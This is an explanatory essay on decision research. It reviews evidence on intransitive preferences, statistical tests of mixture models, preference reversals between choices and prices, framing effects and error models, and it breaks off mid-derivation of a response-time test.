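For up to five options, satisfying the triangle inequalities also guarantees that some mixture of rankings fits. With three options, the three choice probabilities are the coordinates of a point in a cube. Each of the cube's eight corners represents someone who always answers the same way. Six corners are rankings and two are cycles. A mixture of rankings is a weighted average of the six ranking corners, so it lies in the solid that has those six as its corners. Slicing off each cyclic corner with a flat cut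 through the three corners next to it leaves this solid, and the two cuts correspond to the triangle inequalities.

With five options the cube has ten dimensions, one for each pair, and there are 20 triangle inequalities, two for each set of three options. Mathematicians have proved that the probabilities between 0 and 1 that satisfy these inequalities are still exactly those that come from mixtures of rankings. With six options this is no longer true, because some sets of probabilities satisfy every triangle inequality but come from no mixture. According to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, a full description takes 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven, and at least 488 million for eight. The limit of five is purely geometric, but Tversky's design falls within it because he used five gambles.

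The mixture model permits a smaller share of all possible sets of choice probabilities than weak stochastic transitivity does. With three options, it permits two thirds of them, compared with three quarters for weak stochastic transitivity. With five options, the shares fall to about 5% and 12%.

### Why the usual significance test fails

Choice proportions from 20 trials can fall outside the permitted region by chance even if the underlying probabilities lie inside it. Researchers therefore measure how far the data are from the nearest permitted probabilities and work out how likely chance alone is to produce a misfit at least that large. Standard chi-square tables give the wrong probability for claims of the form "at most".

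Suppose we test the claim that a coin lands heads at most half the time, and the coin is in fact fair. In about half of all experiments, it will give no more heads than tails, so the misfit will be zero. The standard tables are meant for claims such as "exactly half the time", where too few heads count against the claim as much as too many. For the "at most" claim, a misfit of any given size above zero is only half as likely as those tables imply.

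The triangle inequalities are claims of this form, but the correction is harder because several of them can meet at an edge or corner of the permitted region, and the right correction then depends on the region's shape near the data. Davis-Stober published a method for calculating it in 2009. Where only one inequality matters, the correction is the same as for the coin. For example, Tversky's fifth participant violated one inequality by a small amount. The standard table gives a 40% probability of a misfit that large by chance, but the correct figure is 20%.

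Tversky's test of weak stochastic transitivity had a boundary problem too. He had tried to allow for it, but in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong distribution. When they used a valid one, only one of his participants violated the condition significantly, not the five he had reported. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. By their count, 110 studies published after 1985 still reported that Tversky had demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

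The correction was too conservative. Ranyard and colleagues used more accurate methods and found that weak stochastic transitivity poorly fits the choices of three of the eight participants. That is fewer than Tversky reported, but it is hard to attribute to chance.

### Tversky's participants and other old data

Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the mixture model on Tversky's data. Two of the eight participants satisfied every triangle inequality. The other six violated at least one, but by their count only the third participant did so significantly. A misfit that large had a 1% probability of arising by chance. The sixth participant was borderline, at 5%, and Ranyard and colleagues also count that participant as a poor fit. Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that a single significant result might be a false alarm, since Tversky had picked these eight from 18 volunteers because they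 seemed prone to cycles.

Tversky's first participant shows how a striking cycle can pass the test. This person usually preferred a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. The exceptions to the first four preferences add up to 25 + 15 + 20 + 15 = 75%, so under the mixture model all four must have held together at least 25% of the time. Any ranking that contains all four puts a above e, so the model requires a over e in at least 25% of trials, or 5 out of 20. The participant chose a in 3. These choices violated six of the 20 triangle inequalities, but all by small amounts, and chance would produce a misfit this large about a third of the time.

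Passing a test like this is weak support for the model, because other models may pass too. Ranyard and colleagues found that for four of Tversky's participants, including this one, both a model that produces cycles and a transitive model fit acceptably. To choose between such models, some researchers use Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data, averaged over everything each model permits. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, applied this method to seven earlier experiments and a new one. Most individuals were classified as transitive, but no single account of how choices vary fit all of them. The account that best fit each person tended to stay the same under time pressure.

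Ranyard and colleagues report that, in Tversky's data, the Bayes factors gave strong evidence against the triangle inequalities for three of the eight participants, including the first. Across four replications with similar gambles, the share was about a quarter. Davis-Stober co-wrote the 2011 article and also calculated many of these figures, so the difference reflects method more than allegiance. On this evidence, changing rankings could explain the choices of most participants in these experiments, but probably not of all of them.

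Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets in which the choices came from groups of people. In 12 of them the choice proportions fell outside the permitted region, and in four they did so significantly, about what one would expect from chance. This is limited evidence about individuals, because a group can fit the model even if all its members have cyclic preferences. Suppose half of a group prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and the other half has the opposite preferences. Every pair then splits evenly, the left-hand side of each triangle inequality is 0.5, and the group fits the model perfectly. Regenwetter and colleagues give a different reason for not dwelling on these results, which is that in some of the studies people could look back at earlier answers and change them, so the answers may not have been independent.

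Only two earlier studies collected many repeated choices from each individual without selecting individuals for showing cycles. In Tsai and Böckenholt's study, none of five people violated the mixture model significantly. In Waite's study of gray jays, four of the 12 birds did.

### The 2011 experiment

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ran Tversky's experiment again with 18 students at the University of Illinois whom they had not screened. They used three sets of five gambles:

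- Tversky's gambles, with prizes converted to 2007 dollars ($22.40 to $28.00).
- Gambles with chances of winning from 28% to 44% and prizes from $20.00 to $31.43, chosen so that every gamble had an expected value of $8.80.
- Gambles for gift certificates, such as about 40 film rentals or seven paperback books, with chances from 18% to 26%. Each student ranked the prizes beforehand, and the ones they liked more came with lower chances.

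The second and third sets were meant to make the trade-offs harder. Each student chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs in each set, for 600 choices. Another 200 distractor trials of the kind Tversky had used and 18 practice trials brought the total to 818. The computer rotated through the three sets and the distractors, and never repeated a pair within five trials of the same set. Students received $10 and played one of their chosen gambles for real.

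The 18 students and three sets of gambles gave 54 data sets. In 36 of them, the choices satisfied every triangle inequality. (The article's text gives the number as 23, but its table of results lists 36. The 2010 paper also reports that 34 of the same data sets fit both the mixture model and weak stochastic transitivity perfectly, so 23 must be a mistake.) Two of the other 18 data sets violated the inequalities significantly, but chance could produce two or three such violations at the 5% level.

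Both significant violations came from the same student, one with Tversky's gambles and one with the equal-value gambles. If they were two false alarms distributed at random over the 54 data sets, they would both come from one student less than 4% of the time. It seems more likely that this student really chose in a way that no mixture of rankings can explain. One such person in 18 would still be a much smaller problem for utility theory than Tversky's paper suggested.

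A test that rarely finds violations might be bad at finding them. To check, Regenwetter and colleagues picked 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from outside the permitted region and simulated a participant for each. The test correctly rejected the mixture model for 76.6% of them, and none of the 1,000 simulated participants landed inside the region by chance. This is good average power, but most of the space outside the region is far from it, so the figure is less informative about people who have mild cycles and often waver.

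The test cannot detect guessing either. Someone who flips a coin on every trial chooses each option with probability one half, which is in the middle of the permitted region. One student's answers to the equal-value gambles fit the mixture model perfectly, although 49 of the 200 sets of three answers formed cycles, close to the average of 50 that coin-flipping would produce. The student may have had a ranking that changed from one question to the next, or no ranking at all, and the proportions look the same either way. The test also assumes that a person's answers are independent of each other, which Birnbaum disputes.

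Regenwetter and colleagues instead conclude from the same numbers that researchers should not measure inconsistency by counting cycles. The student with the two significant violations had only 29 cycles with Tversky's gambles, fewer than several students who fit the model perfectly. Counts can mislead even without chance variation. Suppose someone compares 102 shapes numbered from 0 to 101 and always prefers the higher-numbered shape, with one exception. If they prefer shape 0 to shape 2, their preferences contain one cycle. If they instead prefer shape 0 to shape 101, there are 100 cycles, one through each shape in between. In both cases, reversing one answer would restore the ranking.

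### Majorities that describe nobody

Condorcet's three voters also show that a group's majority preferences may not match those of any member. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but no voter holds all three preferences. A theory that predicts this cycle would fit the majority preferences perfectly and still be wrong about every voter.

Regenwetter and Robinson (2017), in *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research*, argue that this sort of inference is common in decision research. Researchers often compare a theory's predictions with what most people chose in each problem, or count how many choices across all people and problems agree with the theory. Either way, they risk attributing to individuals a combination of choices that exists only in the group. Repeating the experiment does not help, because the same majorities would lead to the same bad inference. The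 replication of prospect theory's findings in 19 countries is therefore good evidence about what majorities choose, but it does not show how many people fit the theory as a whole.

Group percentages put only loose limits on how many individuals show an effect. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*, took the percentages in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper as exactly right for the whole population. On that assumption, between 65% and 99% of people violated independence in Allais's problem, depending on how far the groups who made the two popular choices overlap. The 1979 paper presented 12 such effects, each based on a pair of problems. The weakest could apply to at most 77% of people, so no more than that could show all 12, and possibly nobody does. Even if every effect is as common as the percentages allow, the exceptions to the 12 effects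 add up to 134% of the population, which is enough for everyone to be an exception to at least one.

That is consistent with the percentages, but the truth is probably less extreme. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman checked some patterns within individuals, and most of their 25 students showed the whole pattern of attitudes to gains and losses. But fewer than half of the Stanford students who bet on a football game violated independence. Saying that "people" violate the axiom hides the possibility that about half of these students satisfied it.

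Some effects remain when researchers account for individual differences. Regenwetter and Robinson also examined experiments comparing people who read the chances of each outcome with people who learned them by drawing samples. Earlier researchers had concluded from group choices that people give rare outcomes too much weight when they read the chances and too little when they learn them by sampling. To avoid relying on majorities, Regenwetter and Robinson worked out which patterns of preference across all the problems would fit this hypothesis. One study, with six problems in each form, had 4,096 possible patterns. After allowing for differences between people and variation in each person's own choices, they still found strong evidence for the effect in three data sets.

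Hertwig and Pleskac (2018), in *The Construct–Behavior Gap and the Description–Experience Gap*, welcomed the reanalysis but objected that Regenwetter and Robinson had judged people's weighting against the true chances, although people who draw their own samples may see different outcomes. Someone who stops early may see the rare prize much less often than its true chance. If they then choose as if the prize were unlikely, they may still be giving it plenty of weight relative to how often they saw it. Two people can therefore choose differently because they have different information, even if they would rank the gambles the same way once they knew the odds.

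## The view that the question helps to form the preference

Some psychologists doubt that people always have a ranking for researchers to find, even one that changes from day to day. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people faced with complex, important and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes or surgical treatments, work out a preference when asked for it rather than recalling one they already had. How they work it out depends on the question. If he is right, better measurement need not lead to a single ranking.

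Slovic begins with a joke that Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler had used to make the same point. One baseball umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, and another says he calls them as they are. A third disagrees with both, saying "they ain't nothing till I call them." Psychologists who hold this view also like to say that people build their preferences like architects rather than dig them up like archaeologists. Simon et al. (2008) credit the comparison to two groups of researchers, one of which is Payne, Bettman and Schkade.

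### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The main evidence comes from experiments that ask people about the same options in two ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, made up pairs of bets like this one:

- The safer bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

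On average, the safer bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. In earlier work, Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that people respond mostly to the chances of winning when they choose between bets, and mostly to the amounts of money when they price them. They therefore expected many people to choose the safer bet but ask a higher price for the long shot. Someone who ranks all bets and sums of money in a single order should not do this, because the bet they prefer should be worth more to them.

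In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. The answers for six pairs divided as follows.

| | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Psychologists call the mismatches preference reversals. Nearly all were in the predicted direction, and 127 of the students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. These students were not indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and those who chose the safer bet gave an average of 3.1 whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice.

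Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether careless answers could produce this table. Suppose that a share p of the answers come from people who really prefer the safer bet, that people misreport their preference at a rate r when choosing, and that they misreport it at a rate s when pricing. Call the four cells a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. Then

ad − bc = p(1 − p)(1 − 2r)(1 − 2s)

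(a + d) − (b + c) = (1 − 2r)(1 − 2s)

Dividing the first line by the second removes the error rates and leaves p(1 − p), which is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half, so no error rates fit the data. The model assumes that people make errors equally often whichever bet they prefer. This is doubtful for prices, since hardly anyone would ask more than $4 for the safer bet, while a careless price for the long shot could be as high as $16. The test therefore rules out explaining the data by errors that are equally likely in both directions, but not by errors that mostly raise the price of the long shot.

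Another experiment was much more careful and used real money. Fourteen students answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their first two answers before they gave the third. A roulette wheel was used to set a counteroffer for each bet. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for the counteroffer, and otherwise the student played it. This gave students a reason to name honest prices, because asking for more than the bet was worth to them risked missing a good sale, and asking for less risked a bad one. Six of the 14 still reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and another five did so some of the time.

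Lichtenstein and Slovic made available a full transcript of one student's answers. Three times he chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. Yet he priced the first bet at 400 points each time, the most he could win from it, and the second at 500, 650 and 550. A ranking that changes from moment to moment does not easily explain this. He was consistent within each task, so his ranking would have had to change whenever the task did.

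Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, in a replication reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. One pair of bets offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips or a 2/12 chance of winning 79, with possible losses that made both bets worth 9 chips on average. According to Slovic, the gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 88% of them set a higher selling price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. A gambler's choice therefore barely predicted which bet they would price higher.

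Economists were sceptical at first. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, wrote that they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." They listed thirteen reasons why reversals might be irrelevant to economics, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They then paid participants in ways meant to motivate them, let them say that they were indifferent, checked whether they were inflating prices as a bargaining tactic, and had economists run the sessions. The reversals persisted, and other economists still found many when they raised the stakes or put the money on the desk in front of the participant.

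### Cycles or bad prices

A reversal can arise because a person has cyclic preferences or because the prices they name don't match what they would choose. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these possibilities in 1990 by adding a sum of cash between the person's two prices. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter then asks them to choose between $5 and the long shot, and between $5 and the safer bet.

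| $5 or the long shot? | $5 or the safer bet? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $5 | The choices form a cycle |
| $5 | $5 | The price of the long shot was too high |
| Long shot | Safer bet | The price of the safer bet was too low |
| $5 | Safer bet | Both prices were wrong |

Slovic reports that participants reversed at the usual rate of 40% to 50%, but only 10% of the reversals involved a cycle. In nearly two thirds of the reversals, the person had asked too much for the long shot and would have taken less. So most people who reversed had made choices that fit a ranking. A researcher who had collected only their choices, as in the tests of transitivity by Tversky and by Regenwetter and colleagues, would have found nothing wrong.

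These results suggest, but do not establish, a simple defence of the ordinary theory, that choices reveal the ranking and prices measure it badly. A price counts as "too high" here only because it disagrees with a choice. Slovic points out that this does not make the choice the person's true preference, and there is evidence that choosing has its own bias.

### How the form of the answer affects its content

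Slovic favours compatibility as the explanation for high prices, meaning that an attribute counts for more when it is on the same scale as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so someone pricing a bet they like starts from the prize and adjusts downwards for the chance of losing. Psychologists call this anchoring and adjustment. People tend to adjust too little, which barely affects the price of a bet that nearly always pays its $4 but greatly raises the price of one that pays $16 a third of the time. In the first experiment, students priced the long shots $3.56 above their average payout and the safer bets 7 cents below theirs.

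Lichtenstein and Slovic found more direct evidence when they asked 66 students to choose between the bets in 49 pairs and to price each bet, this time by stating the most they would pay to play it. When the long shot's prize was bigger relative to the safer bet's, more students gave the long shot the higher price (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prizes had no effect on which bet they chose. Possible losses strongly affected choices but had no effect on which bet got the higher price. One student in the experiment with real money said he had looked at the odds when choosing, but at "relative point value" when naming prices.

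If compatibility causes reversals, they should become rarer when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this with prizes such as a week's pass to the local cinemas or a dinner for two, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. This supports the explanation, though the remaining 24% must have some other cause. The explanation also predicts reversals in choices that involve no gamble. When people compared $1,600 in a year and a half with $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later one.

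Choosing seems to make people give more weight to the attribute they consider most important. In one study that Slovic describes, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Asked to choose, 67% took that programme. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers imply which programme they prefer. Someone who thinks the programme that saves more lives would be equally good at $40 million, for example, should reject it at its actual cost of $55 million. By this measure, only 4% favoured it. Slovic's explanation is that "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give for a choice, while filling in a number forces people to trade lives against money.

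So choosing may exaggerate the importance of lives, and matching may exaggerate the importance of money. Neither method obviously reveals what people want. The way a question is asked also affects people's answers about public goods. Irwin and colleagues asked people about cleaner air and a better computer, and 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer. This is awkward for economists who value wetlands or wildlife by asking people what they would pay.

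Schkade and Johnson found many cases in which people put a higher price on one bet but rated another as more attractive. Participants seemed to start from the prize when pricing and from the chance of winning when rating, so the same person could rank the bets differently in the two tasks.

People who build interactive software have begun to study these formats. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people guide a program that either summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. Each person gave feedback through one of six interfaces. Some rated one result at a time, some compared two, and others rated or ranked several. Everyone could also answer "I don't know."

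People who rated one result at a time took more rounds to finish than people who compared two. In the news task, people who had to rank the results without ties answered "I don't know" more often than people who could rank two results as equal. Some of them were probably indifferent and had no other way to express it. Without the "I don't know" option, the interface would have recorded these answers as preferences, as forced choice does. Each person used only one interface, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would have ranked the same results differently with another. The best evidence that people rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked still comes from experiments with bets.

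### Lives saved and lives lost

A change of wording can have a similar effect even when the form of the answer stays the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the second programme.

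This shift is harder to blame on faulty measurement than a mismatch between choices and prices is. Both groups chose between two programmes, and there is no good reason to treat either wording, "saved" or "die", as the correct one. Prospect theory can explain the shift and predict its direction, because the wording moves the reference point that separates gains from losses. But a health official cannot use the theory to work out which programme people would rather have.

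The effect has replicated well, though it is usually smaller than in 1981. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies with similar problems. In those studies, 63% chose the sure option when it was described in terms of gains, and 41% when described in terms of losses. In later experiments that varied the subject, the numbers and the layout, the gap averaged about 26 percentage points. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries also found a clear effect.

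Most of these experiments give each person only one version, so they do not show how many people would change their minds. If 63% choose the sure option when the wording describes gains and 41% choose it when the wording describes losses, between 22% and 59% of people would switch from the sure option to the gamble when the wording changed from gains to losses. The remaining 41% to 78% may have a settled attitude to the risk.

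Some kinds of framing work less well. Meta-analyses of health messages that stress the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting have found very small effects, most of them not significant. Describing a single feature of something in positive or negative terms has a more reliable effect. In a meta-analysis of 25 studies about food, positive descriptions improved people's attitudes a good deal but barely changed their intentions.

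The two versions of the disease problem may also differ in meaning. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. "400 people will die" might likewise mean at least 400. On that reading, the sure option is better in the first version than in the second, and people who switch are not inconsistent. In most earlier studies, the effect disappeared when the experimenters spelled out both halves of every option.

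In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) found that some of the framing effect remained even with complete option descriptions, but only 97 participants saw these. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 Americans, 477 of whom saw complete descriptions, and got the same result. Ambiguity therefore seems to explain only part of the framing effect.

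### Whether practice reveals a preference

Many economists reply that people do badly in these experiments because they are answering unfamiliar questions for the first time, with little at stake. Plott later developed this reply into the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they are. On this view, early answers are poor evidence about preferences.

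The best support comes from experimental markets. Letting people trade bets was not enough to remove reversals. But Slovic, who has no stake in defending the economists, reports that Chu and Chu in 1990, and later Cox and Grether, got rid of them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) describe the result of Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, more cautiously, as a reduction in how often reversals occurred. Experience with the product itself can help too. Describing beef as 80% lean makes it more appealing than describing it as 20% fat, but Kühberger notes that such effects shrink or vanish once people have tried the product. (The same is often true of decoys.)

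It is less clear what people learn in these markets. A trader who loses money whenever their prices contradict their choices has a reason to bring the two into line, whether or not they had a preference to begin with. Either lowering their price for the long shot or starting to choose it would end the losses. The reversals could therefore have disappeared whether practice revealed an existing preference or only made people's answers consistent. To show that it revealed a preference, an experiment would have to start similar people with different questions and find that they end up with the same ranking. Final rankings that still depended on the starting question would show that practice had only made people consistent.

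Knowing the subject does not seem to be enough to stop the question from influencing people's preferences. The casino patrons were used to gambling, though not to selling their bets. Kahneman wrote that when Tversky tried the disease problem on public health officials, including people who make decisions about vaccines, they were susceptible to its wording.

The pandemic allowed a larger test, because by autumn 2020 almost everyone had heard months of argument about policies that would cause or prevent deaths. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, gave 1,000 Americans a version of the disease problem about COVID-19 restrictions. The gap between the two wordings was only about 5 percentage points and not statistically significant. Taken alone, this result seems to support the discovered preference hypothesis.

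But Gaines compared his result with 11 other estimates from 2020, and most were at least as large as the effect that many laboratories had jointly found before the pandemic. Within his own survey, the gap was about 20 points among people who had lost a friend, relative or colleague to the disease, and 6 points among those who had not. The first group had only 134 people, so the difference may be chance, but one would expect the opposite if personal experience settled people's preferences. Gaines's version also told people that the sure option would save "200 of those 600 people", which made it easier to see that the two options had the same expected result. This wording may have shrunk the gap more than months of living through a pandemic did.

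## Whether the departures are more than noise

Mistakes and changes of mind can make someone with a ranking choose in a cycle, or lead someone who follows expected utility theory to make the popular pair of choices in Allais's problem. If such noise is the only cause of cycles and Allais-type choices, they should be no more common than would be expected from people's error rates. To test this, researchers need to measure those error rates without assuming that people have rankings.

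### What choice proportions hide

Regenwetter and colleagues tested transitivity using the proportion of times a person chose each option. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objected that people with very different preferences can have the same proportions. He created two hypothetical data sets in which a person chooses between A and B, B and C, and A and C, and repeats all three choices 100 times.

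| Choices in one repetition | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Cycle: B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| **Total choosing A over B** | 66 | 66 |
| **Total choosing B over C** | 67 | 66 |
| **Total choosing A over C** | 33 | 34 |

The first person's choices always fit a ranking and the second person's never do, yet both people pass the triangle inequality. The sum is 0.66 + 0.67 − 0.33 = 1.00 for the first and 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98 for the second. We can no longer tell whether Tversky's participants resembled the first person or the second, because the surviving records do not show which answers each participant gave together.

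Looking at whole patterns of answers helps only if the answers within a repetition are related. Regenwetter and colleagues assumed that they are independent and that a person draws a fresh ranking for every question. Birnbaum tested this on the data from their 2011 experiment by counting how many of each student's answers matched between every two of the 20 repetitions. If the answers were independent, the number of matches would not depend on how far apart the repetitions were, but for 15 of the 18 students it fell as the repetitions got further apart.

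Birnbaum and Bahra found larger changes. One participant finished the first day with 60 answers that fit a ranking perfectly in each of three sets of gambles. A week later, the same person gave the opposite answer to all 60 questions. In the first of their three experiments, 10 of 51 people reversed all their answers to a set of 20 questions at least once. Someone who drew a new ranking for each question would reverse all 20 less than once in a million comparisons. These people seem to have held one ranking for a while and then switched to another. This supports the idea that rankings change but undermines the statistical test that Regenwetter and colleagues built on it.

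### Measuring errors by asking twice

Birnbaum prefers a true-and-error model, in which a person has fixed preferences within a block of trials but sometimes chooses against them by mistake. The preferences may change between blocks and may be cyclic. He compares these mistakes to errors in judging weight. Someone who lifts a 100-gram coin and a 105-gram coin only once each has about a 20% chance of judging the lighter one heavier.

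Suppose a person answers the same question about x and y twice in a block. Let p be the probability that they truly prefer x during that block, and e the probability that they err on any one answer. They can choose x both times by preferring x and making no errors, or by preferring y and making two:

P(x both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

Similarly,

P(y both times) = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²

P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e)

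The last formula does not contain p, so we can work out the error rate from inconsistent answers alone. If someone contradicts themselves 18% of the time, e is 0.1, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. We should then expect about 10% of their answers to be wrong even if their preferences are transitive.

Birnbaum applied the model to 327 people who had twice answered the same questions about gambles like Tversky's. For one pair, 181 people chose the safer gamble both times, 75 chose the riskier one both times, and 71 switched. The 71 switches imply an error rate of 12%, and the best estimate of p is 72%. With these values, the model predicts that about 184 people will choose the safer gamble twice and 74 the riskier one twice, very close to the actual numbers. If the two answers were independent, we would expect only about 143 and 37. Much of the gap between these figures and the actual ones arises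 because different people like different gambles, so it counts against pooling people's answers more than against the mixture model for one person.

With three pairs of options, the model has an error rate for each pair and a probability for each of the eight possible sets of true preferences, two of which are cycles. Birnbaum illustrates the method with invented data from 200 repetitions. These data satisfy the triangle inequality, since 0.795 + 0.600 − 0.405 = 0.99, which is below the limit of 1.

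| Choices in one repetition | Data | Mostly cyclic model | Best transitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 25 | 24.6 | 49.3 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A (cycle) | 71 | 70.7 | 49.3 |
| A over B, C over B, A over C | 39 | 39.8 | 30.0 |
| A over B, C over B, C over A | 24 | 23.8 | 30.0 |
| B over A, B over C, A over C | 6 | 6.4 | 12.4 |
| B over A, B over C, C over A | 18 | 18.3 | 12.4 |
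| B over A, C over B, A over C (cycle) | 11 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| B over A, C over B, C over A | 6 | 6.2 | 8.2 |

In the mostly cyclic model, the person's preferences follow the first cycle 66% of the time and the ranking A, C, B the other 34%, with error rates of about 20%. Its chi-square statistic, which measures how far predictions are from data, is 0.10. For the best transitive model it is 32.9, and a value above 6.6 would be surprising if the model were correct. The transitive model can produce so many cycles from rankings only if people get the choice between A and C wrong half the time. It then predicts equal numbers in the first two rows, where the observed numbers are 25 and 71.

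### How many people have cyclic preferences

The example shows that the older test can miss cycles, but its numbers are made up. When Birnbaum applied his method to real data, he concluded that the evidence against transitivity was "underwhelming". He estimated that about 1% of the participants in his experiment with Gutierrez had truly cyclic preferences among three of the gambles they compared. In his three experiments with Bahra, he looked for the most common pattern in each person's answers to each set of gambles. This pattern was the same for both ways of presenting the questions in 333 cases. It was cyclic in only seven of them, which came from six of the 136 people.

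Cycles are more common with gambles designed in a different way. Butler and Pogrebna used sets such as this one, in which each gamble has three equally likely prizes in pounds:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10 whatever happens.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

If someone plays the gambles separately, X has a 2/3 chance of paying more than Y, Y has a 2/3 chance of paying more than Z, and Z has a 5/9 chance of paying more than X. Butler and Pogrebna expected that people who always picked the more probable winner would choose in a cycle, taking X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. They had 100 people answer the questions for 11 such sets of gambles twice.

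*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets, but they ran in the opposite direction from the one expected. For X, Y and Z above, 26 people gave the same unexpected cycle both times, and nobody gave the expected one both times. Birnbaum estimates that 51% truly had the unexpected cycle for this set, compared with an average of 18% over all 11. The 51% is doubtful because the true-and-error model fits this set badly, but guessing is still an unlikely explanation for 26 people repeating the same cycle, since a guesser would have a 1 in 64 chance of doing so.

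In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) tested whether a few people always choose in cycles or many people sometimes do. He had 24 students answer each question from four of these sets 60 times, twice in each of 30 short sessions. He excluded two students whose answers were close to random. Seven of the other 22 had cyclic preferences at least part of the time, by a test that would wrongly flag about 1% of transitive people. Only two students had a cycle as their most common pattern, and 14 showed signs of changing their preferences during the experiment.

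One of the seven, S20, mostly ranked the gambles in the first 21 sessions. In the last eight sessions, S20 gave the same cyclic answers for all four sets every time, 192 answers in all. Yet S20's overall choice proportions satisfy the triangle inequality for all four sets and weak stochastic transitivity for three of them. So the weakness Birnbaum had illustrated with invented data also affects real data.

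Seven in 22 is far more than the 1% or 2% in Birnbaum's earlier experiments. One reason is that he chose the four sets with the most cycles in Butler and Pogrebna's study. Another is that so many repetitions can reveal even occasional cycles, and one of the seven had cyclic preferences only about 8% of the time. The direction of the cycles did not replicate well. For these four sets, the unexpected cycle accounted for an estimated 33% of true preferences in Butler and Pogrebna's data but only 5% in Birnbaum's. The data deviated significantly from the true-and-error model for three of the 22 students, including S20, though S20's last eight sessions are clear enough without any model.

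### What response times add

Timing people's choices is another way to separate preferences from mistakes. When two options are almost equally attractive, people take longer to choose and are more likely to pick the one they like less. Psychologists have found both patterns for over a century, in choices and in judgments of physical differences. So if someone usually picks x quickly and occasionally picks y slowly, the choices of y are probably mistakes.

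Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, turned this idea into a test. They suppose that a person comparing x with y has a strength of preference, s, that is positive when it favours x and negative when it favours y. It fluctuates from one occasion to the next around an average, v. The person chooses x when s is positive and y when it is negative, and chooses faster the further s is from zero. The sign of v is what counts as the person's preference. The test identifies a preference for x if, for every time t,

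p(x) F(x, t) ≥ p(y) F(y, t)

Here p(x) is the proportion of trials on which the person chooses x, and F(x, t) is the proportion of those choices made within t seconds. In other words, for every value of t, the person must have chosen x within t seconds at least as often as y.

To see why this is enough, note that choosing within t seconds means that s was more than some distance c from zero. The condition therefore requires s to be at least as likely to exceed c as to fall below −c, for every c. The average of s is

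v = ∫ P(s > c) dc − ∫ P(s < −c) dc

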